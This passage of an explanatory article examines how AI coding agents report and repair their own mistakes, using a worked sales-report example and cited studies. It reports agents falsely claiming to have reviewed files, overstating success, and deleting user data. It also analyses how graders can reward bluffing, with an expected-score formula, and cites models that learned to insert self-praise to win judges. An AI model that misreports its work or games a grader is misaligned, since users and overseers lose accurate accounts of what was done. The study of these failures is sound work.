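| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
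| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

So the user could have learned of the gap from the agent in about one in five incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 mostly said nothing about its coverage, while Claude Opus 5 always addressed it but was wrong more often than right. Agents that made false claims about their coverage missed the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. Requiring agents to delegate work to subagents improved their coverage, but most of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading.

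Model developers now also test for false reports of success. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores the Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours it looks for. The published figures suggest a large improvement. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. A personal wiki, jc-aiwiki, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave about 17 times fewer dishonest self-reports than Sonnet 4.6 and never misreported flawed results in one test. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, also identifies honesty in agentic work as an area of improvement.

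The 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 is hard to reconcile with its 73.6% in the file reviews. Both may be right, because a test of how honestly a model summarises code may be a poor measure of whether it keeps track of files it never opened. The system card figures are also second-hand and come from the developer's own test, so Smyth and colleagues' results are a better guide to long jobs in which the agent has to report what it has not done.

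Neither kind of test covers misreading very well. Smyth and colleagues compare an agent's report with its transcript, but an agent that has misread a request may still describe its work accurately. Before step 19, the Q1 agent could have truthfully reported that it had compiled the January-to-March figures and emailed them to the leads. As with a plan, the user would catch the error only if the report gave the months.

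### Why agents might overstate success

A common explanation for inaccurate reports is the way models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader only runs tests on the finished code, an honest report doesn't raise the score. If the grader reads the closing message but can't check it properly, a confident claim may score higher than an honest admission.

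Suppose an agent hasn't finished a task. It gets a reward of *a* for admitting this. If it claims success, it gets 1 when the grader believes it, which happens with probability *q*, and loses *k* when the grader catches it. Claiming success pays better on average when:

`q > (a + k) / (1 + k)`

If an admission scores 0.2, a false claim that fools the grader scores 1, and a false claim that gets caught scores 0, bluffing has a higher expected score than admitting whenever the grader is fooled more than 20% of the time. If a caught claim scores −1 instead, the grader would have to be fooled more than 60% of the time. Better checking means the grader is fooled less often, so it helps in both cases.

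Some evidence suggests that training can work this way. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without improving accuracy. An assistant trained with a method called SALMON began adding notes that called its answers helpful or perfect, and the researchers had to add a rule against this. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Højmark and others suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they predict graders will reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

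But graders aren't always so easy to fool. In another study that Yang and colleagues cite, a fixed persuasive reply with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. Neither Qwen-AgentWorld nor the assistant trained with SALMON was a coding agent writing up its work. Yang and colleagues claim only that current rewards "may favor" completion. Their study and Smyth and colleagues' both examine finished models, so neither can separate the effect of training from other possible causes, such as an agent losing track of which files it opened or passing on a subagent's claim without checking it, which Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can do.

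The explanation is plausible and probably partly correct, but nobody seems to have tested it by training the same coding agent with and without a reward for accurate reports. If Anthropic's reported gains also appear outside its own tests, they would suggest that the tendency can be reduced, whatever its cause.

### What an apology adds

A short apology makes clear that the agent considers the result its own mistake, so the user doesn't have to argue the point. The user has lost time, and a bare list of deleted files can make the mistake seem trivial.

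Admitting the mistake may not do much for the user's mood. In the cases Yang and colleagues studied, 40.28% of developers' messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. When they left out the messages in which developers first raised the problem, the figure was still 30.71%, even though the agent had admitted the problem in every case. The study didn't compare agents that apologised with agents that only gave the facts, so the developers might have been angrier without the admission.

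An apology becomes a problem when it replaces information. Baude got the facts first, and Claude wrote that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness" only after he replied with an expletive. By then the apology could do no harm, but it contained nothing he could use, because he couldn't guard against "carelessness" the way he could guard against the command that deleted the files. The Replit agent's explanation that it had panicked has the same problem. Agents produce such accounts of their motives after the event, and the accounts may not describe what led to the action.

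A dramatic apology can also mislead, because a user who reads "catastrophic failure" may reasonably assume that the agent has assessed the damage. In Lemkin's case, the agent used strong language while giving wrong advice about recovery. He also asked it to rate the severity of what it had done out of 100, but such a rating doesn't replace trying the rollback.

One sentence of apology is usually enough. It should follow the urgent facts and name the mistake, as in "I should have checked which calendar the firm uses before emailing anyone."

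### Two reports on the Q1 task

Suppose the Q1 agent has searched the backups and old exports without finding the 12 missing notes. It has corrected the report and the dashboard and sent the leads its correction, but it hasn't sent them the new figures yet. A poor report might look like this:

> You're right that Q1 should be April to June, and I'm sorry for the mix-up. I've fixed the report, refreshed the dashboard and updated the regional leads. No sales data was lost.

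A better one would be:

> Twelve staff notes are missing from the sales-by-product table on the dashboard, and I couldn't recover them. My script deleted all the notes in that table, and I hadn't saved a copy. Could you ask the sales team to fill in the 12 products listed in missing-notes.md? Anyone who still has the old dashboard open can copy the notes from the screen, as long as they don't refresh the page. Could you also check your introduction to the report? It still quotes the January-to-March total of £4.1 million, and the April-to-June total is £4.6 million. I haven't changed your text. Both tables and the figures in the report now cover April to June, as you confirmed. I had taken Q1 to mean January to March, and I should have checked before emailing anyone. I restored 20 of the product notes from a query I ran early in the task, so they may lack any edits made after that. The regional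 table has its old notes back, along with one that a colleague added today. I sent the three regional leads the wrong figures at 10:40 and a correction at 13:15, and I don't know whether anyone used them in between. I haven't sent the new figures yet. The January-to-March version is on the branch q1-jan-mar, with copies of both tables.

The poor report is friendlier and much quicker to read, and several of its statements are true. "No sales data was lost" is true but misleading, like the reassurance about Gaubert's branches, because the sales figures survived but the notes didn't. "Updated the regional leads" could mean that the leads have the new figures, but they have only a message telling them not to use the old ones. The claim that all three tasks are complete is false, and a user who believed it might go into a meeting expecting the leads to have the right numbers.

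The better report opens with the loss because the sales team has limited time to copy the notes from an open browser tab. Ideally, the agent would have sent that paragraph earlier as a separate warning. The request about the introduction comes next, so a user who stops reading there will have seen both things they need to do.

Naming the months the agent used by mistake lets the user look for the wrong figures in places the agent doesn't know about, such as a slide made from the first draft. If one of the leads presented the figures to a client at noon, the user can tell from the times of the two emails that they were the wrong ones.

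The report also separates what the agent restored from what it reconstructed. The 20 notes came from an early query, so they could be missing a colleague's later edit, and the agent couldn't have detected this by looking at the table. Without the warning, staff would have no reason to reread those notes.

The better report is about six times as long, which is a drawback if the user is busy. The agent could put the first two paragraphs in its message and the rest in a file. It shouldn't cut the line about the new figures to shorten the message, because the user asked for the leads to be told and that still needs to be done.

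## Resuming the task and checking that the recovery held

Suppose the user reads the Q1 agent's report, asks the sales team to fill in the missing notes, and replies "Thanks, please finish the rest." The agent still has to check the charts and send the April-to-June figures to the three leads. It now has the correct definition of Q1, but the January-to-March one remains in its context and in several files, so a later step could easily use it by mistake.

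### Where the old reading survives

The context contains 18 actions on the January-to-March task, along with the £4.1 million total and the text of the email, but only a few short messages that contradict them. If the agent wrote a to-do list at the start, the last item may still be "email the leads the January–March summary". Liu and colleagues' "xxxx" test showed how readily a model is influenced by recent history.

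The repair has added more copies of the wrong quarter, in the branch q1-jan-mar and the saved dashboard tables. The agent was right to keep them, but a search for Q1 sales totals will now find two versions.

Some coding agents also keep notes between sessions, which some harnesses write automatically. A note saved before step 19 might read "the Q1 report covers January to March". According to *Always-On Agents*, systems that update a stored fact rarely re-examine the summaries they derived from the old version, so a stale summary can remain alongside the corrected fact. A search can even rank the old summary above newer evidence because the summary matches the query better.

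Agents in real sessions sometimes revert to earlier behavior. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.30% of their episodes, about 700, to the agent failing to carry earlier context forward. In one case, the agent returned to an earlier user interface style. The count is rough because the cause labels were often wrong.

### When the details arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into smaller pieces. One was a maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, while two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals at most one further fact in each message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours instead of the correct five.

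The tasks covered Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, maths, captions for tables, and summaries of long documents. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in three formats: the original request, the request split into pieces and listed in a single message, and the same pieces spread over a conversation. This produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

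The models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the pieces were listed in one message, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the pieces were spread over a conversation, mostly because the models became less consistent. Their near-best results fell by 16%, while the gap between their good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also performed worse when the instruction came in only two pieces.

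Laban and colleagues traced part of the problem to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then relying on their own wrong answers. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better. Their responses were about a third longer, and longer responses tended to contain more assumptions.

In a smaller experiment on translation, the models didn't get lost, probably because each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation unchanged. The Q1 correction affects every sales figure in the report, so it is closer to the snowball problem. However, the models Laban and colleagues tested only wrote text, and the users added missing details without saying that anything was wrong. Here the user has said which quarter is right, which should help.

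### How newer models do

Newer models have improved, though the evidence is patchy. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* covers a later test by Laban's team, in which the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Laban suspects real losses may be larger because his simulated users are unusually cooperative.

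In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Most of its loss came at the first follow-up, after which it recovered 3.2 points. The model judging the answers didn't have the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down correct answers that reused them. The follow-ups were also new requests, not corrections.

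Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, tested directly for relapse and found none. He gave two current models a rule, made an unrelated request, and then checked whether the result still obeyed the rule. It did in every trial he could judge, which was 15 in the main test and eight in an extension where he asked the model to restructure the work. These samples are small, so they don't rule out occasional relapse. If models dropped the rule 18% of the time, a set of 15 trials would still show no failures about one time in 20.

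Sato's rule was also in the context from the start, and nothing there contradicted it. The Q1 agent has to follow a correction while its context is full of work that did the opposite. Sato's trials are a good reason not to expect every model to forget its instructions, but they don't test this harder case.

### How models respond to an objection

A user can't assume that an objection will change a model's answer, or that it will change only wrong ones. In April 2026, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, gave five models about 5,100 maths word problems, roughly half of which had no answer. They then followed up every response in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its particular answer, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", whatever the problem was. These are the results for the problems that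 did have an answer, with ranges covering the three follow-ups:

| Model | Kept a right answer | Replaced a wrong answer with the right one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B distilled version | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 almost never abandoned a right answer, but they rarely corrected a wrong one. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes but also abandoned at least three in ten of its right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks like the best compromise in the table, though its correction rate is uncertain because it got only about 50 of these problems wrong. On the problems with no answer, Claude answered 36 1,127 times, which suggests that it was easier to steer when nothing in the problem determined the answer.

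None of the follow-ups told the model the right answer, and the researchers had picked 36 because it was never correct. The study measures how readily a model reconsiders. A clear correction like "April to June" should be easier to follow. If the Q1 user had asked only "Are you sure about the dates?", one model might have kept January and another might have changed dates that were already right. An agent can guard against both mistakes by checking the dates against the file header and last year's report before deciding whether to change them.

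The wording of a correction probably matters too. Sato also studied 18 public accounts by people who build software with AI tools. In the four clearest comparisons, the next version reflected a correction when the correction stated something that could be checked, such as a sketch of how the columns should line up. "Every sales figure should fall between 1 April and 30 June" is checkable in this way, unlike "the dates look off". In a fifth account, the tool followed a checkable correction but dropped it in a later version. These accounts are self-reports written after the event, so they are suggestive at best.

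### Continue, cut back or start again

The Q1 agent can resume in the same conversation with the correction at the end, cut the context back to a point before the misreading, or start a new conversation with a complete statement of the task.

Laban and colleagues tested something close to the first option. In one version, the user repeated every detail in a final message. In another, each message repeated all the earlier details. These are average scores over four of the six kinds of task:

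| Format | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Details listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Details spread over a conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Spread out, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Spread out, with earlier details repeated in each message | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss, but the models still scored 18 and 14 points lower than when the same list opened a new conversation. The difference must come mostly from the earlier exchange above the list, including the models' wrong answers. Both models are now old, and the gap is probably smaller for current ones.

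Shortening the context removes some of that material. In *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which a user asks for changes to a web page over several turns, reducing the token limit from 30,000 to 10,000 raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 42.0 to 47.8 on one measure and from 52.1 to 54.2 on another. When all the requests came in a single turn, it scored 76.1 and 73.5, so the shorter context made up only a small part of the difference.

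A cut would also remove information the agent needs, such as the record of both emails to the leads. AgentRewind's results showed how badly an agent can do when its context doesn't match its files.

Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything it has been told and taking the result to a new conversation. The user should read that summary first, because a model that misread the request may repeat the mistake in it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports substantial gains from having a second model rewrite the user's messages to make the intention explicit, but that model may also misread the request.

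For an agent, the new statement has to describe the current state of the work as well as the request. The Q1 user could start a new session with this:

> Finish the sales report for fiscal Q1, which is April to June. The report and both dashboard tables already contain April-to-June figures, with a total of £4.6 million. Check the charts, then email the figures to the three regional leads. They received January-to-March figures by mistake at 10:40 and a correction at 13:15, so the email should say that these are the replacement figures. Staff are filling in missing notes in the sales-by-product table, so don't overwrite it. The branch q1-jan-mar and the saved tables contain the wrong quarter. Keep them as backups but don't use them.

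Writing this takes a few minutes, and the new session won't include anything it leaves out. With only a few steps left, the Q1 agent can reasonably continue in the old conversation, where it still has a full record of what it sent. If it had found the mistake at step 19, with most of the writing still to do, a new session would probably have been worth the effort.

Training may eventually make restarts less necessary. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) describes a two-step method for training small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to wait or ask when a request was incomplete. Each was then trained to answer at the end of a long conversation the way it answers a complete request. On maths problems, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Large commercial models might respond differently to this training.

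### What to keep after a rollback

An agent that returns to an earlier state would like to keep what it learned on the way. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, built a system for this, published in September 2026:

1. Before each action, the system saves the state of the environment and the agent's context.
2. A reviewer, which is the same language model in another role, looks at the trajectory when the agent asks for help or after a set interval. The interval is four to eight steps by default and is shorter when the last review found cause for concern.
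3. If the reviewer decides to roll back, the model narrows the history to a stretch that probably caused the failure. It then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch at which the problem is absent, which preserves as much good work as possible.
4. The system extracts lessons from the steps it is about to discard, restores the environment and the context, and gives the agent the lessons.

The lessons cover the objective, facts about the environment, the routes the agent has tried, and the reason the latest attempt failed. They leave out the agent's current state, because many observations from the discarded steps stop being true after the rollback. Suppose an agent moves a mug from a cupboard to a table and the system then undoes the move. The observation that the mug is on the table is no longer true, but it is still useful to know that the mug started in the cupboard. Yu and colleagues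 treat any observation that depended on an undone action as history, and the agent has to check it again before relying on it.

This matters more after a misreading, because some of what the agent observes is the result of its own mistakes. Before the repair, the Q1 dashboard showed January to March only because the agent had put those months there. If a note recorded this as "the dashboard uses calendar quarters", the agent's error would look like independent evidence for the old reading.

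Yu and colleagues tested the system on household tasks, science experiments and general questions that need tools. These are average success rates across the three:

| Model | No recovery method | Best of four other recovery methods | Yu and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.20% | 43.91% | 47.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.86% | 58.06% | 69.43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.91% | 73.50% | 76.54% |

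The system had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. It rolled back about once per task in the science experiments, compared with about three times for GA-Rollback, an earlier method.

In the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, the success rate was 67.89% with no recovery method, 69.37% with rollback alone, 70.48% with the lessons alone, and 76.75% with both. The gains from either part alone were small enough to be due to chance. An agent that only rolls back may repeat its mistake, and one that only keeps the lessons still has to work in the state the mistake left behind.

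Yu and colleagues also prove that the best possible policy for their system is at least as good as the best policy for a more restricted system, because their system could always copy that policy. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee better results in practice.

Their system would need to change to handle a misreading, because it stores the objective once and never updates it. That is sensible in tests where the goal is clear. But if the Q1 agent had stored the objective as "compile the January-to-March figures", every rollback would have returned it to the wrong task, even as its notes on how to do that task improved. A safer system would store the user's exact words and add each correction below them.

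### The next session

Misreadings and other failures tend to cluster. Tang and colleagues looked at consecutive sessions in the same repository and found that the probability of a session containing at least one failure was 0.519 if the previous session had one and 0.336 if it didn't. All seven kinds of failure recurred in the next session more often than expected by chance, and execution slips were the most persistent.

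It would be natural to conclude that one bad session causes the next, for example through stale notes or half-repaired files. That may happen, but the numbers don't establish it. Suppose half of all sessions come from difficult repositories, where 62% of sessions contain an episode, and half come from easy ones, where 20% do. Suppose too that no session has any effect on the next. A bad session would then be followed by another with probability:

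`(0.62² + 0.20²) / (0.62 + 0.20) ≈ 0.518`

After a session without an episode, the probability would be:

`(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.38 + 0.80) ≈ 0.335`

These figures almost exactly match the observed ones, even though nothing carries over between sessions. The real repositories probably differ in many ways, such as code quality, the agent used and how quickly the developer objects. Some consecutive sessions are also parts of one unfinished job. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary what carries over between sessions, for example by clearing the agent's notes in half of them.

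Whatever the size of the effect, correcting the notes takes very little time. The Q1 agent should replace the old note instead of adding a contradictory one, and the new note should say where the information came from and how far it applies:

> In the quarterly sales report and dashboard, Q1 means April to June (confirmed by the user; the fiscal year starts on 1 April). The sales team's planning sheet uses calendar quarters.

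A shorter note such as "Q1 always means April to June" would make the opposite mistake likely the next time someone asks about the planning sheet.

### Judging whether the recovery is complete

Wink's definition of recovery asked whether an agent had stopped misbehaving and was making progress. A complete recovery has to meet five conditions, which the Q1 agent can check like this:

| Condition | What the agent does | What it finds |
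|---|---|---|
| The result fits the corrected request | Adds up the April, May and June sales again and goes through each part of the request | The total is £4.6 million everywhere, but the leads don't have the new figures yet |
| The wrong effects are gone | Searches the report and dashboard for January-to-March dates and totals, then looks at every chart | The old total appears only in the user's introduction, but the top of one chart cuts off the bar for June |
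| Other people's changes survive | Compares the introduction with the version the user committed, and the notes with the saved copies | The introduction and the colleague's note are intact, and staff have filled in five of the 12 missing notes |
| The agent's report matches the actual state | Rereads its message to the user one claim at a time | "I haven't sent the new figures yet" will be out of date as soon as it sends them |
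| The misreading doesn't return | Corrects the saved note and the to-do list, and labels the backups as the wrong quarter | It can't confirm this yet |

The chart problem comes from the inventory, where the agent marked the layout as the same on either reading. In fact, it had capped the chart's axis at £1.6 million to suit the January-to-March sales, and June's sales were higher. Searching for mentions of the wrong months couldn't have found this, because the axis setting doesn't include a month. The agent has to look at the finished chart or check where each number in the layout came from.

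The agent should now leave the sales-by-product table alone because staff have added five new notes to it. Regenerating the table as a final precaution could delete those notes and repeat the agent's earlier mistake.

The agent should do the first three checks before it emails the leads, because it can't take an email back. After sending the figures, it should look in the sent folder to confirm that the email went to all three leads, and then tell the user that the last part of the request is done. The wrong email will stay in the leads' inboxes, so for them the second condition can only mean having a clear correction and the right figures.

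The last condition is about the future, so the agent can only remove the likely causes of the same mistake happening again. A simple test is to open a new session and ask which months the Q1 report covers. If the answer is January to March, the old misreading is still in a note or file that the new session can access. The test takes under a minute and changes nothing.

Later work can undo a completed repair. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 coding tasks, adding or changing a requirement at each of eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so current ones may do better. Still, if the user asks for another chart next week, the agent should recheck the dates and the total after making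 it. A small script that fails when a figure falls outside April to June would automate the date check.

### What existing tests leave out

No benchmark described so far checks all five conditions. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* covers, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 127 with updating it, and only 27 with any form of rollback, which the survey calls the rarest capability. These proportions are approximate because the survey describes its collection as a map of the field, not a complete count.

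The 27 works also cover three kinds of rollback: restoring an agent's stored information, reversing a partly finished job, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The survey finds the last kind even rarer. An agent can meet the survey's definition of rollback by restoring its own notes, which would not help the three regional leads.

Benchmarks that let agents act in realistic settings mostly score whether the action was right. AppWorld uses simulated apps and people, and τ-bench uses customer service with rules to follow. According to the survey, neither scores whether an agent could trace and undo a wrong action that it took because of outdated information. Momento, a newer benchmark, requires agents to recheck what they learned in earlier sessions before acting on it, which could prevent some mistakes but doesn't test whether agents can repair them. The survey proposes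 a protocol that scores how agents change and recover stored information, but so far it reports only a pilot.

Recovery-Bench, from the agent company Letta, comes closer because it starts agents from a damaged state, which can show whether they can repair it. To test recovery from a misreading, it would also need to give the agent the conversation that led to the damage, because much of the difficulty lies in continuing with the wrong reading still in the context.

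Researchers could extend Gulati and colleagues' experiment, in which the agent already receives a missing detail partway through a task. They could add a colleague's edit to one of the agent's files, a message the agent has already sent, and a saved note containing the wrong assumption. They could then separately score the finished work, the agent's handling of the colleague's edit, its follow-up message and its report. Finally, asking the agent one question in a fresh session about what the original request meant would show whether the old reading persisted.
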